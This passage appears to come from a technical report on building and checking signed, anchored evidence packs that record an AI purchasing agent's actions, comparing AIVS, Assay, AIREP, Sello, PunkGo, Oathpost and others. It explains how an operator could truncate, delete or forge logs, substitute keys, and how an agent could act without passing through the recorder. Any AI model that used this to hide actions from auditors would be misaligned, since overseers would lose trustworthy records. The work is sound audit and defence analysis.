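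The purchasing company would have to adapt the format. Yamakawa defines profiles for finance, creative content and legal work, but none for purchasing. The `integrity` field has room for one Merkle root, while a pack covering November would have 30 daily roots. Yamakawa also doesn't define what the pack hash covers. It can't cover the manifest that contains it, and two programs could reasonably differ on what else to include. The company should record its choices in an extra manifest field, along with the rule it followed for hashing records, because the draft is inconsistent about that rule.

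### What rests on the operator's word

The completeness field contains a flag, `invariant_valid`, which is true if every attempt has exactly one outcome. The company's software sets this flag, so a dishonest company could set it to true without counting anything. A verifier with all 10,000 records can repeat the count, but one with only three records has to trust the company.

The conformance level is also mostly an assertion. Gold level requires a hardware module for the signing key and a yearly outside audit, but the manifest doesn't require evidence of either. The creation time comes from the company's own clock, unless the company has the finished pack timestamped. Even when the events of each type are tallied correctly, the totals can be wrong if the software mislabelled events.

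*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an evidence package comes from the same system whose integrity may be in doubt. To reduce this reliance on the operator, it proposes linking each record to a hardware-backed report on the state of the machine, which a separate service then assesses. The experiment was small and used a software imitation of the security chip, so it shows that the records can be linked but not how well the protection works on real hardware.

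### AIVS, Assay and AuditWeave

Other designs bundle a different unit of work and protect less of it. The table summarises what their own documents describe:

| | VAP | AIVS | Assay | AuditWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit covered | a chosen period | one agent session | one run of an AI system | one workflow |
| Chain or tree | both | chain, with an optional tree for web pages | hashes of whole files | chain |
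| Signature | on each record and the pack | optional, on the chain's overall hash | on the manifest | planned |
| Offline check | with the pack and trusted keys | with a script in the archive | with a separate program | with the software library |
| Stated limit | assumes the signer records only genuine events | key and times are self-reported | the operator could fabricate a run | someone who controls storage could rebuild the chain |

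*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September, defines a compressed archive with five required files: a log, a manifest, a signature, a public key and a Python script that checks the rest. The recipient needs only Python to check the chain. For organisations that prohibit running bundled scripts, Stone recommends a separately distributed verifier. This would also suit a supplier that distrusts the sender.

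The AIVS hash covers seven fields of each record, including the tool's name and the time, but not the inputs, outputs or error message. Stone leaves these out so that software can redact or shorten them without breaking the chain. But if the order price is in the inputs, someone could change €480 to €400 and the chain would still pass verification. The same omission undermines Stone's claim that a bundle can prove exactly which JavaScript code an agent ran, because both the code and its hash are stored in the inputs.

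Stone's written verification steps also never check that the overall hash in the signature file was computed from the records. They check that the records link to one another and that the signature matches that hash, so a program that followed them literally would accept an old signature with an entirely new log. To prevent this, the program has to recompute the overall hash from the records and compare it with the signed one.

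The software tool Assay produces an evidence pack for each run. According to Assay's *Reviewable evidence packets for AI system claims*, the pack contains the records, a manifest with the files' hashes, a signature on the manifest and two verification reports, one for software and one for people. The checking program reports separately whether anyone has altered the evidence and whether the run met its declared standards, so a purchase made without a required approval could pass the first check and fail the second. In Assay's demonstration, changing one byte produces a hash mismatch. The reports inside the pack come from the operator, so the supplier should run the check itself.

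By default, Assay records hashes of prompts and responses instead of their text, so an evidence pack for a purchase might not show the price. Assay's optional public ledger doesn't solve this, because it stores only fingerprints, and the packs stay with their authors.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that links each conclusion to the documents, data and model outputs behind it. A reviewer can start with a purchase, for example, and work back to the supplier's offer. Checking a chain of 10,000 events took 122 milliseconds. The library is more useful for finding evidence than for proving who produced it. Signatures, readable reports for export and anchored Merkle roots are still planned, so it could supply records for a pack but is not yet a complete pack format.

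Nakrani's library detected all 2,000 alterations in a test, including 500 deletions. A plain chain can't reveal the removal of its last event, so either the test never removed that event or the software also stored the chain's original end. Nakrani doesn't say which. The test did not include an attacker who rebuilds the entire chain.

### Two packs for the same day

The purchasing company can prepare a full pack for an auditor and a small one for the supplier. It should build both from the same frozen export so that they contain the same root and the two recipients can compare it.

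| | Full pack | Small pack |
|---|---|---|
| Records | all 10,000, about 6 MB | the three disputed outcomes, about 1.8 KB |
| Proofs | none needed, because the verifier can rebuild the tree | three, at most 1,344 bytes in total |
| Shared contents | root with its signed record count, anchors, public keys, rules in force | the same |
| Manifest | describes the whole day | describes the selection and how the company made it |

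Adding the three matching attempts to the small pack would show what the agent proposed before each order, and it needn't make the proofs longer. If each attempt is next to its outcome in the tree, as records 3,999 and 4,000 are, three proofs that each cover an attempt and its outcome take 1,248 bytes in total, slightly less than proofs for the outcomes alone.

The packs let a verifier ask different questions:

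| Question | Full pack | Small pack |
|---|---|---|
| What price did the company record for each disputed order? | yes | yes |
| Did that record exist, unchanged, when the company anchored the root? | yes | yes |
| Which rules and approval does the record name? | yes | yes |
| Is the chain unbroken through the day? | yes | no |
| Does every recorded attempt have an outcome? | yes | no |
| Did the agent place other orders with this supplier? | yes, as far as the records show | no |
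| Did other orders above €450 have a manager's approval? | yes, as far as the records show | no |

Even the full pack starts partway through a longer chain. Its first record contains the hash of the last record from 15 November, which isn't in the pack. The company should include that record, or at least its hash and an inclusion proof under the previous day's anchored root, so the verifier can connect the two days.

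The small pack needs a clear statement of its scope. Its manifest would show a total of three events while its anchor record shows 10,000, and Yamakawa's required fields don't include one for marking a pack as a selection. An extra field reading "3 of 10,000 records, selected by order number" would keep the supplier from mistaking the difference for lost data. The company should also state whether the completeness flag covers the three records or the whole day, since a reader could take it either way.

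### Faults that spoil a pack

A pack often lacks the rules that applied when the system acted. Record 4,000 refers to the rule set "purchasing-12", but the supplier can't tell from the name what the rules required, and the company could edit them later without changing the name. The pack should include the text of the rules, and each record should contain a hash of that text. ProofPack has a place for the policy file, while Yamakawa's layout has no directory for one. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026), a prototype for AI training, puts a hash of the rules in each run's manifest and keeps the rules fixed until the run ends. A purchasing company might change its approval limit partway through the day, so the approach in *Poster: Towards ProofWeave* (2026) would be safer, because it links each decision to the policy in force at that moment.

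The rules for checking a pack can also change. In *A2A-CaseVerify*, they are part of the program and have no version number, and Alshammari and Bahsi warn that different rules could produce a different verdict on the same evidence. The pack should therefore name the versions of both the verification rules and the purchasing rules. The supplier should still get the agreed version of the verification rules independently, because a company could otherwise choose weaker rules that its pack would pass.

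Another mistake is to supply the public keys only inside the pack, where a forger could replace them along with the records. The company should give the supplier the key's fingerprint beforehand, perhaps in their contract, so that the supplier can check the enclosed key against it. The company also has to keep old public keys and the dates when they were valid. If the company changed keys at the end of October, a pack covering October and November needs both keys, and a verifier who has only the newer one would reject all the October records.

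Original documents, such as the supplier's order confirmation, can go missing even when their hashes survive. Brömme notes that a verifier needs the retained original to make meaningful use of an anchored hash. Shortening text can cause the same problem. For example, Stone's reference software cuts outputs to 2,000 characters, which could remove a price near the end of a long confirmation. Before signing the pack, the company should match every document hash to a stored file and list any missing files in the manifest with the reason.

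An evidence pack can also include a valid record that belongs to a different event. Alshammari and Bahsi tested this in their message design by pairing an insurance claim with an earlier medical result from the same case. The result was genuine, but the claim's signed reference pointed to a later one, and their verifier rejected the pair. The purchasing company could make the same mistake if the agent ordered part A-1107 twice in a day and a clerk attached the approval for the other order. The software should therefore match records by their hashes or identifiers, not by item or date.

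The summaries in an evidence pack may not match its records. If the export stops at 18:00 and the manifest takes its totals from the live database five minutes later, those totals may include an outcome that isn't in the pack. A cover letter may give the price as €400 when the enclosed record has €480. The company should produce every total and summary from the exported files and regenerate them after any change. The cover letter should also state that the signed records take precedence, so that nobody can later rely on a typing error in the letter.

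## Checking a pack without trusting its maker

To find out how far it can rely on the company's pack, the supplier should run the checks with its own program on its own machine. Yamakawa's draft requires operators at Silver and Gold level to offer a web service that checks the chain and returns a field called `chain_valid`, but the company's software sets both that field and the completeness flag in the manifest.

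An independent program can also miss records if it reads them through the company's systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, mentions the risk of a capped read. If the company's interface returned only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the program would check those correctly but never read the rest.

The checks need little computing time. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) estimates that a laptop could verify and decrypt 100,000 signed records in about 32 seconds, so a day's worth of 10,000 records should take a few seconds.

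### Ten checks in order

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a failure looks like | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get keys and expected roots from outside the pack | the verifier knows whose signatures and which root to look for | no outside source, or a key that differs from the one in the contract | the company changed keys and forgot to announce it |
| 2. Check file hashes and the pack signature | the key holder signed exactly these files | a hash or the signature does not match | a damaged download, or a mail program that changed line endings |
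| 3. Reject malformed or ambiguous input | every correct program reads the same values | duplicate keys, inexact numbers, an unknown format version | an export fault, or a verifier that is out of date |
| 4. Recompute record hashes | each record matches its stated hash | one hash differs, or all of them do | the two programs hash different fields |
| 5. Check record signatures and key status | the holder of an accepted, unrevoked key signed each record | an invalid signature or a revoked key | the verifier used the previous month's key |
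| 6. Check chain links and sequence numbers | the records form an unbroken series | a gap, a repeated number or a wrong predecessor | the pack holds only a selection, or the export sorted records differently |
| 7. Recompute inclusion proofs | each record lies under the stated root | the calculation ends in another root | a proof from another day, or a wrong record count |
| 8. Match the root to its anchor | the root existed by the anchor's date | the anchor covers a different value | the software timestamped a hash of the root instead of the root |
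| 9. Check continuity between epochs | no epoch is missing from the period | a wrong link or a jump in the numbering | the pack covers separate days on purpose |
| 10. Compare the content with outside facts | the record agrees with evidence the company does not control | different prices, items or times | tax, delivery charges or a later amendment |

Checks 2 to 7 can all pass even if the company recently fabricated the history, and only the anchor in check 8 rules this out.

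The pattern of failures often indicates the cause. If all 10,000 record hashes fail, the two programs are probably hashing different fields, as they would if each followed a different one of the conflicting rules in Yamakawa's draft. The supplier can try the other rule and, if every hash and signature then passes, state in its report which rule it used. If a single record fails while its neighbours pass, somebody has changed it or a fault has damaged it.

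Msebenzi relies on sequence numbers for the order of records, and uses timestamps only to detect a clock that runs backwards by more than a set tolerance. Beshane's program works out a record's place in the tree from its sequence number instead of accepting the position the operator supplies. Between epochs, it checks both signatures, the hash of the earlier epoch's statement, and that the record numbers continue without a gap. If 16 November ends with record 10,000, the next day must begin with 10,001.

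### Why the key must come from elsewhere

A forger who invented 10,000 purchases could sign them with a new key and put the matching public key in the pack's `keys` directory under the company's name. If the supplier used that public key, checks 2 to 7 would pass, but they would show only that one key signed everything, not that it belongs to the company. Beshane's verifier therefore never accepts a key's presence beside a signature as proof of where the key came from.

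Msebenzi makes the same point about the verdict VALID. Unless the person running the check supplies a trusted key, VALID means only that the chain is consistent under the key that came with it. The program must therefore report which key it used and where that key came from.

The contract is the best source for the company's key fingerprint. The company's website also works, but the company could replace the key there to disown an inconvenient pack, so the supplier should save a dated copy. If two keys appear under one name, Msebenzi's verifier has to stop instead of choosing between them.

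Some records contain a web address for the key. A program that follows an address in a record it has not yet checked could be tricked into contacting machines inside the supplier's network. Msebenzi therefore allows only encrypted connections to named hosts with public addresses, and at most one redirect, within the same site. If the download fails, the program must not use another source of keys.

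The supplier may also have received an expected value without asking for one. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate program signs an agent's calls to outside services and attaches the latest hash of its record chain to each call. A supplier that saved the hash sent with the 10:42 order could look for it in the pack. If the company had since changed any earlier record, the hash would no longer be in the chain.

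### Dating a revoked key

Suppose a thief copies the company's signing key on 20 November and the company revokes it on the 25th. Signatures made before the theft are still genuine, so the supplier should not reject every record signed with the key. But the thief can sign a new record and date it 16 November, before the theft. The supplier can't use the date inside a record to tell a genuine record from a forged one, because whoever signs the record also writes the date.

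Figuera proposes using the time at which a transparency log took in the entry. A thief with the signing key can write any date into a record but cannot change when an independent log received it. In Sello, the protocol that Figuera describes, a verifier rejects a record if its key is on the revocation list and the log's time is at or after the revocation time:

| Record dated 16 November | Log's time | Result |
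|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 16 November | accepted |
| Forged after the revocation | 27 November | rejected |
| Forged between theft and revocation | 22 November | accepted, wrongly |

As the last row shows, the rule limits the damage to the period between theft and revocation. The company could backdate the revocation to the theft, but the rule would then also reject its genuine records from those five days.

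Comparing the record's time with the log's time would catch the forgery in the last row. Yamakawa requires this comparison and recommends a limit of 300 seconds for records anchored in batches. That limit is too short for daily anchoring, which the same draft permits. The purchase at 10:42 would be more than seven hours older than an anchor at 18:00, so the check would reject it along with nearly all of the day's honest records. For a daily epoch, the limit has to be a little over 24 hours.

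The rule also lets a dishonest company disown everything it signed on 16 November by announcing that somebody stole its key on the 15th. A verifier should therefore ask for independent evidence of when the company published the revocation, and be suspicious of one that first appears after the dispute.

After a theft, Yamakawa has the operator anchor all the affected records again under a new key. The new anchors have later dates and may cover forged records as well as genuine ones, so the company should keep the old anchors too.

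### AIREP

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, describes an experimental protocol for recording what happened to a single AI decision. Ordinary logs often treat "the system blocked it" and "somebody sent the stop command" as the same event, although a command can get lost on the way. AIREP has four types of record, which it calls artifacts:

| Artifact | What it reports | Possible values | What it leaves open |
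|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | a ruling on an input under a stated policy | release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human, kill | whether anyone carried it out |
| Control | the sending or receipt of an instruction | dispatched, received, delivery failed | whether the action ran |
| Execution | the executor's account of the action | executed, failed, suppressed | whether it had the intended result |
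| Effect | the state that someone observed afterwards | observer is the executor, independent or unknown | whether the decision was right |

Each artifact also includes a statement of what it does and does not cover. The hash input begins with the protocol version and the artifact type, so nobody can present a signed Decision as an Execution. The verifier checks the raw bytes for duplicate keys before a JSON parser can discard one.

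A Control artifact contains a hash of the authorised action, and an Execution artifact contains a hash of the action that ran. If D_auth and D_exec are these two hashes, the verifier tests whether

D_auth = D_exec

Both artifacts also refer to the instruction, although this test does not use the instruction's hash. A match means that the two records describe the same action, but it does not prove that the action took place.

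AIREP grades each record in three assurance classes:

- **AIREP-Core** means that the record has the right structure and its hash is correct. A forger can produce a whole chain of such records.
- **AIREP-Authenticated** adds a valid signature from a key that the verifier has accepted from an outside source and that nobody has revoked.
- **AIREP-Witnessed** adds a signed statement from an independent witness giving the chain's latest hash, its length and the time. This exposes a chain that somebody has since cut short.

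Abak treats revocation more strictly than Figuera. If a key is on the revocation list when the verifier runs the check, all records signed with it drop to Core, whatever their age. Revoking the purchasing company's key on 25 November would downgrade every genuine record signed with it. Abak's rule is safer when records have no independent date, but Figuera's preserves more evidence when they do.

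The verifier must know the witness as a separate party and have a policy that accepts it. A second key does not make a witness independent, because one company can hold several keys. Even a separate witness could be dishonest and sign two versions of the chain.

A program called a reconciler then compares the artifacts with one another and gives each test one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
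|---|---|---|
| SATISFIED | the tested condition holds | the authorised and executed hashes match |
| FAILURE | the condition does not hold, or a record reports a failure | the hashes differ |
| MISSING | the evidence is not in the pack | there is no Execution artifact |
| NOT_EVALUATED | something the test depends on is invalid or unclear | the Execution artifact fails its own hash check |
| INDETERMINATE | the evidence allows more than one answer | one artifact reports "executed" and another "suppressed", with no way to order them |

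The overall result is FAILURE if any test failed. Otherwise it is INCOMPLETE if any test ended in one of the last three states, and SATISFIED only if every test passed.

The evidence that AIREP works comes mostly from its author, Abak. All 54 commands in the release test succeeded, including those that tested altered records and wrong keys. Abak's project maintains both the Python and the JavaScript verifier, so both could contain the same misinterpretation of the specification. Abak also applied the four types to Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, and generated 31 artifacts from 11 invented scenarios. Nous Research has not adopted the protocol.

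Two outsiders have built parts of the system. Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that produces records for version 0.1.2, and both reference verifiers accepted its output on the first attempt. The work also showed that the old specification was ambiguous about which bytes to sign. Joel Hillier, of the company Certisyn, wrote a verifier for version 0.2. Its results matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, but this was not a blind test because the test package included the expected results.

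The two programs use different versions, so nobody has shown that an independent producer and an independent verifier can work together on the same version. Abak requires such a test before a stable release. The project has also had no comprehensive outside security audit, and Abak reports no speed or storage measurements.

### The approved order and the sent order differ

In the second disputed purchase, the supplier says the agent ordered a part at €560, while the company paid €520. The company's pack passes checks 1 to 9. The supplier's program then compares the two action hashes, which differ:

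```
Control:    authorised action   3b7d…
Execution:  executed action     e21c…
```

The hashes do not reveal what changed, so the supplier asks for the text of both actions:

```
authorised: {"item":"B-2203","price_eur":"520.00","qty":1}
executed:   {"item":"B-2203","price_eur":"560.00","qty":1}
```

The checker first hashes each text and confirms that the results match the two recorded hashes. Without this check, the company could supply any text it liked. The checker then compares the fields and finds that a manager approved €520 but the software sent an order for €560.

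The difference might have been harmless. If one program had written the price as `"520"` and the other as `"520.00"`, the hashes would also have differed. The gateway might have added a delivery date after the approval, or the manager might have approved the higher price later in an artifact missing from the pack. If the company had lost the original texts, the mismatch would still count as a failure, but nobody could determine its cause.

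Here the company's own signed records support the supplier's account of the price. They also show that the company's approval process failed to stop the order. Whether the company owes the extra €40 depends on their contract.

### Everything passes and the price is wrong

In the first disputed purchase, the agent accepted €480, but the company's gateway wrote €400 into every record. The gateway computed both action hashes from the false price, so the hashes match. An Effect artifact from the same gateway also contains €400. The gateway signed the records with the right key, and the company timestamped the day's root that evening. Checks 1 to 9 pass, and with an independent witness every record would reach AIREP's highest class.

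*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, treats a signed record as the signer's commitment to its accuracy, not as proof that the action happened.

Only check 10 can expose the error. The supplier's order confirmation lists €480, but the supplier also has an interest in the outcome and might have written the confirmation after the dispute began. The confirmation is stronger evidence if the supplier signed it and had it timestamped on 16 November. In Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a record of it and publishes the record in a log. Only the agent's owner, here the company, can decrypt that record, so the supplier would also need its own timestamped copy.

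Even then, the supplier could have recorded a false price on the day. Figuera proposes checking for this by comparing records from several services that took part in the same action. For instance, a price quoted to the delivery firm for insurance could support one side's account. Sello depends on services choosing to sign such records, and Figuera puts its adoption in 2026 at zero.

*Who Audits Whom* argues that hardware-backed reports on a machine's state can stop a company from fabricating a record before committing to it. Such a report could reveal that the company had replaced the approved gateway software with a dishonest version. It would not help if the approved software itself contained an error, because the report would correctly show that the machine was running the approved version.

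### Checks that did not run

A verifier that skips a check can give a bad record a good result. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a case in Project Veraison, an open-source program that assesses reports from security chips. To prevent anyone from reusing an old report, the verifier sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the signed report. One of Veraison's schemes never checked that the nonce in the report matched the one sent, so an old report sent again in a new session still received the rating "affirming". The result also included the new session's nonce, which made it look as if the program had checked it.

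Sokolov's fix adds the comparison, and the same old report then receives "contraindicated", the worst rating. Sokolov found the same gap in the source code of a second scheme, but three others Sokolov examined do check that a report is new. The tests used a software imitation of the chip, but the fault was in the verifier.

The one disagreement in Hillier's test of AIREP was of this kind. The expected result for a signature check was PASS, but Hillier's program reported NOT_EVALUATED because it had already found that the key was revoked and did not test the signature. Abak's project attributes the disagreement to an error in the expected results, not in the verification rules.

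Msebenzi's verifier returns one of three verdicts: VALID, INVALID if a record fails against a known key, or UNVERIFIABLE if the program cannot complete the checks. The last two need different responses, since a supplier can ask for a missing key but should object to a bad signature. But the draft has the program check the request hash before the signature. If someone changes the arguments of an order, the hash check fails first and the verdict is UNVERIFIABLE, the same as for a missing key, so the program should also name the check that failed. Msebenzi cites a related draft by Gomes Marques that likewise forbids merging separate results into a single yes or no.

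Counting a missing check as a pass would also reward the company for withholding evidence. In the dispute over the €560 order, the company could remove the Control artifact with the approved price, and the program would have nothing to compare with the executed order. If the program printed only "valid", the supplier wouldn't learn about the mismatch or the removal. AIREP's result would instead change from FAILURE to MISSING, and the supplier would know which artifact to ask for.

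## Finding actions and records that are missing

A verifier can notice a missing record if something else in the pack refers to it. But if the purchasing company deletes every trace of an order before it builds the day's tree, or its software never records the order, nothing in the pack refers to the order and checks 1 to 9 in the previous section pass.

Capture completeness means that every action in scope produced a record. Retention completeness means that every record the software produced is still in the set that the Merkle root covers. The next section covers the case where a company keeps a complete set but hands over only part of it.

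| What happened | What failed | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's script ordered a part without going through the gateway | capture | 10,000 valid records, none of them about that order |
| Someone set the gateway to ignore one supplier | capture | valid records for all the other suppliers |
| A crash erased the last few seconds of the log | retention | a slightly shorter valid chain |
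| An administrator deleted an attempt and its outcome at 17:00 and rebuilt the chain | retention | 9,998 valid records |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of a company's own entries cannot rule out a violation. If the company does not record a forbidden action, its signed entries and the checkpoints are the same as if the action had never happened. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. That log's hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

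*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. A separate measure, record fidelity, reflects whether each record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A record of an order without its price counts towards coverage but does not help settle a price dispute. An auditor needs to know how many relevant actions took place to calculate the coverage rate, and cannot get that number from the log.

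### Truncation and sealed totals

A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a record was deleted from the middle of a log, unless the company renumbers and re-signs every later record. Renumbering is risky for the company if an outsider already has one of those later records. For example, a supplier that received signed record 9,000 with an order could show that the rebuilt log has a different record under that number.

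Truncation, the removal of the newest records, is easier. If the company deletes records 9,941 to 10,000 before it builds the tree, the other 9,940 still have the right numbers, links and signatures, so none of them has to be re-signed.

Truncation can also happen by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent's tool call may run and stores each decision in a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database. In five runs, Shaw crashed the database while it was set to confirm writes before they reached the disk. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, but all the chains still verified. Shaw found the loss only by comparing the chains with the clients' own notes. With the default setting, which waits for the disk, the same crash lost nothing.

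To detect truncation, a verifier needs a count or a hash that does not come from the shortened file. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, describes two ways to provide one. First, the verifier can get the expected count or the chain head (the hash of the newest record) from another source, although an auditor who has only the company's file would have to ask the company for it. Second, the company can sign a total when it closes the log.

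The company has to sign a separate statement of the total number of records, because numbering alone doesn't reveal records missing from the end of the log. If the last remaining record is number 9,940, a running count of 9,940 in that record only repeats its number. But if the company has signed a statement that 16 November ended with 10,000 records, comparing the log with the statement shows that 60 are missing.

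A sealed total protects records only after they are sealed. If the company deletes 60 records at 17:55 and seals the day at 18:00, the signed total is 9,940 instead of 10,000. An independently held chain head, such as a hash sent to the supplier with the 10:42 order, protects the records written before it. Records written after the last such message remain unprotected until the company anchors the day's root and record count.

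### The attempt-outcome rule

Yamakawa's draft has a rule, the Completeness Invariant, for finding missing records without outside evidence. Every attempt must have exactly one outcome, and every outcome must point to its attempt. For each type of task,

attempts = successes + denials + errors

Yamakawa calls this a "mathematical guarantee" and writes that it prevents selective logging, meaning the omission of inconvenient records. The purchasing company's day satisfies the rule, with 5,000 attempts, 4,600 successes, 350 denials and 50 errors. The table shows what happens if the company changes the records before it seals the day:

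| Change | Attempts | Outcomes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 4,600 + 350 + 50 = 5,000 | passes |
| Delete 20 successes but keep their attempts | 5,000 | 4,580 + 350 + 50 = 4,980 | fails |
| Delete 20 attempts but keep their successes | 4,980 | 4,600 + 350 + 50 = 5,000 | fails |
| Delete 20 attempts together with their successes | 4,980 | 4,580 + 350 + 50 = 4,980 | passes |
| Replace 20 successes with timeout errors | 5,000 | 4,580 + 350 + 70 = 5,000 | passes |

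The rule catches orphans, which are attempts without outcomes or outcomes without attempts. It does not catch the deletion of matching pairs. Checking the links between records does not reveal these deletions either, because every remaining outcome still points to a remaining attempt. Checking links does help if one outcome is missing and the software has recorded another twice, since the totals would still balance. The records would also pass the rule if the software never recorded the 20 purchases.

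Under the draft, a verifier allows a grace period for actions still in progress, 60 seconds by default and 300 at most. When it ends, the draft lets the software record an artificial outcome, `TIMEOUT_ERROR`, to keep the totals balanced, so a deleted success can look like an ordinary timeout. An auditor should list all the timeouts and ask the suppliers whether those orders arrived. Legitimate orders can also break the rule. If the software records an attempt and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it, the attempt either breaks the rule or gets a false timeout. After a false timeout, the real outcome becomes a second one, which also breaks the rule.

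Yamakawa's claim is therefore too strong. The rule is a good test for crashes and programming errors, and it stops a company from admitting an attempt while hiding how it ended, but the company can still hide the whole purchase. The rule would be stronger if the company had to send a hash of each attempt to an outsider before placing the order. It could then no longer delete the attempt and would have to account for the outcome.

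### Comparing the records with another system's counters

Doğru proposes coverage reconciliation, which compares the gateway's records with activity counters in the database that the agent uses. An agent that reaches the database without the gateway leaves no record there, but the database still counts its queries. The comparison covers a set period, called the window, and works as follows:

1. A program saves the database's counters at the start and end of the window. There is one counter for each kind of statement.
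2. The program rejects the whole window if any counter went down, because someone may have reset it to hide activity.
3. For each counter that rose, the program works out which tables the statement used.
4. It looks for a record from the same window that names those tables.

The program also looks for records with no matching activity, and gives every item one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Possible causes |
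|---|---|---|
| matched | the activity and a record name the same table | normal operation |
| observed-without-receipt | the database counted activity on a table that no record names | a bypass, a failed log, or counters that cover other programs |
| receipted-without-observation | a record names a table with no counted activity | a false record, or activity just outside the window |
| excluded | a rule set by the operator removed the item before the comparison | routine database maintenance |
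| indeterminate | the evidence does not settle the matter | unknown tables, or clocks that may disagree |

Doğru forbids counting indeterminate items as matched or including them in a coverage percentage. An item without a record does not prove wrongdoing, because several ordinary faults can also leave a record missing. Excluded items need particular attention, because an operator can write a rule that removes what an auditor is looking for. The result must therefore list each exclusion with its rule, although this shows only that the rule existed, not that it was justified.

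An early version of Doğru's software falsely warned that someone had bypassed the gateway. The database's clock sets the start and end of the window, while the gateway's clock sets the records' timestamps. In one test, a record's timestamp was three seconds before the start of a two-hour window, so the software ignored it and reported database activity with no record. A gateway clock running three seconds slow could have had the same effect.

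The software now reports such a case as indeterminate. The first version of this fix allowed an old record to hide a real gap. When a tester supplied a record from 23 hours earlier that named the same table, the software suggested that the clocks might disagree. It no longer suggests this if the time difference is longer than the window, but the result remains indeterminate unless the operator has stated how far the clocks may differ. If the stated limit is five seconds, a record from 23 hours earlier no longer hides the gap.

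Coverage reconciliation would not find the 20 deleted purchases. It matches tables rather than individual actions, since one request can cause several database statements. A single surviving record that names the `orders` table can account for any number of statements on it. The method can reveal that an agent used a table that no record mentions, but not that it made 4,600 purchases rather than the 4,580 on record. To find the missing 20, an auditor would have to compare the suppliers' order numbers with those in the records.

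The method also offers less protection if the purchasing company runs both the gateway and the database, because its administrator may be able to suppress the counters as well as the records. Resetting the counters invalidates the window, but the company can avoid detection by never publishing a result. Doğru concludes that protecting against such an operator requires a record that the operator cannot write to. A supplier's order list or a bank statement would meet that condition. Doğru lists one implementation, the Conarium gateway, which has run at one site since July 2026.

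### Records signed by the receiving service

If the suppliers used Sello, Figuera's protocol for records signed by the receiving service, a purchase would go through these steps:

1. The agent presents an access token, a signed digital pass that includes the owner's public encryption key.
2. The supplier's system checks the token and carries out or refuses the order.
3. It writes a record with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the order and the reply.
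4. It encrypts the record with the owner's key, signs it and submits it to a transparency log.
5. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks each entry's signature and inclusion proof, and decrypts it.

The encryption key is inside the signed token, so a manipulated agent cannot substitute someone else's key and keep the owner from reading the record.

Each signed and encrypted record is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the order. In Figuera's laptop tests, creating a record took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Records for the day's 4,600 successful purchases would therefore need 2.1 MB and about two seconds of processing across all the suppliers. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the times don't include the time needed to reach a real log. A supplier could submit its records in the background after answering the agent.

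The token's hash remains readable in the log, so an auditor who knows the token could count the entries without decrypting them, and ask for an explanation if the log has more orders than the company's records. But the company could give the agent a second token for purchases it wanted to hide, so the auditor needs an independent list of tokens. The company's gateway stopped most or all of the 350 denied orders before they reached a supplier, so the auditor could not use Sello to check whether any of those records were missing.

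Sello also cannot reveal an action that involves no participating service. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. If the agent orders by email from a supplier that does not use Sello, the log looks the same as if the agent had done nothing. Certain services could publish regular signals, called heartbeats, so that a missing signal would suggest suppression. Figuera has not built such a system, and it would not expose a purchase from a supplier outside the scheme.

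A supplier could also collude with the company by signing a false record or omitting a real one. Comparing records from several services helps only if at least one of the services is honest, and it isn't possible when a purchase involves only one supplier.

The main obstacle is lack of adoption, since a supplier has to do extra work for records that mostly benefit its customers. Figuera suggests this could change if the law required such records or if payment systems paid only for calls that had them.

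### Recording at a point every action must pass

A company can instead send every order through one program that records it before passing it on. Unlike Sello, this method can also record internal denials and works with suppliers that sign nothing. The method fails if the agent has another way to place an order.

Zhang's PunkGo puts this kind of recorder on a personal computer. Zhang calls it a kernel, but it is an ordinary program that runs outside the operating system's kernel. The agent runs commands itself and reports the results to PunkGo, which checks the report's format and records what the agent claims. An agent could therefore act without reporting, unless other software prevents it.

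To test completeness, Zhang submitted 20 actions. PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted ones and rejected the other five without recording them. This result meets Zhang's definition of completeness, which covers only actions that pass the permission check and stay within the agent's resource budget. But if the purchasing company's denials came from that permission check, all 350 would be missing from the log, and an auditor could not see how often the agent had tried to break the rules. Zhang suggests recording rejections as an optional extension.

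PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process an action. At 10,000 entries, producing an inclusion proof took about 19 milliseconds, because the software first loads every hash in the tree. For the same reason, adding entries became so slow that Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000. Zhang assumes that PunkGo's code is correct, the hardware works properly, and nobody with administrator rights interferes.

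On Linux, the audit framework and small monitoring programs called eBPF programs can record every file opened and every program started from within the operating system's kernel, whether or not the agent reports it. But, as Zhang points out, these records do not show which purchase each event belongs to, and an administrator can edit the audit framework's plain-text logs. Comparing such logs with the agent's reports could expose unreported actions, but Zhang leaves this to future work.

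Oathpost enforces a stricter order by saving each decision in the database before telling the client whether the call may run. If it cannot save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen programs, network failures and full storage. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, no decision that reached a client was missing from the chain.

Oathpost also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second limit. A recorded approval therefore does not prove that the purchase took place.

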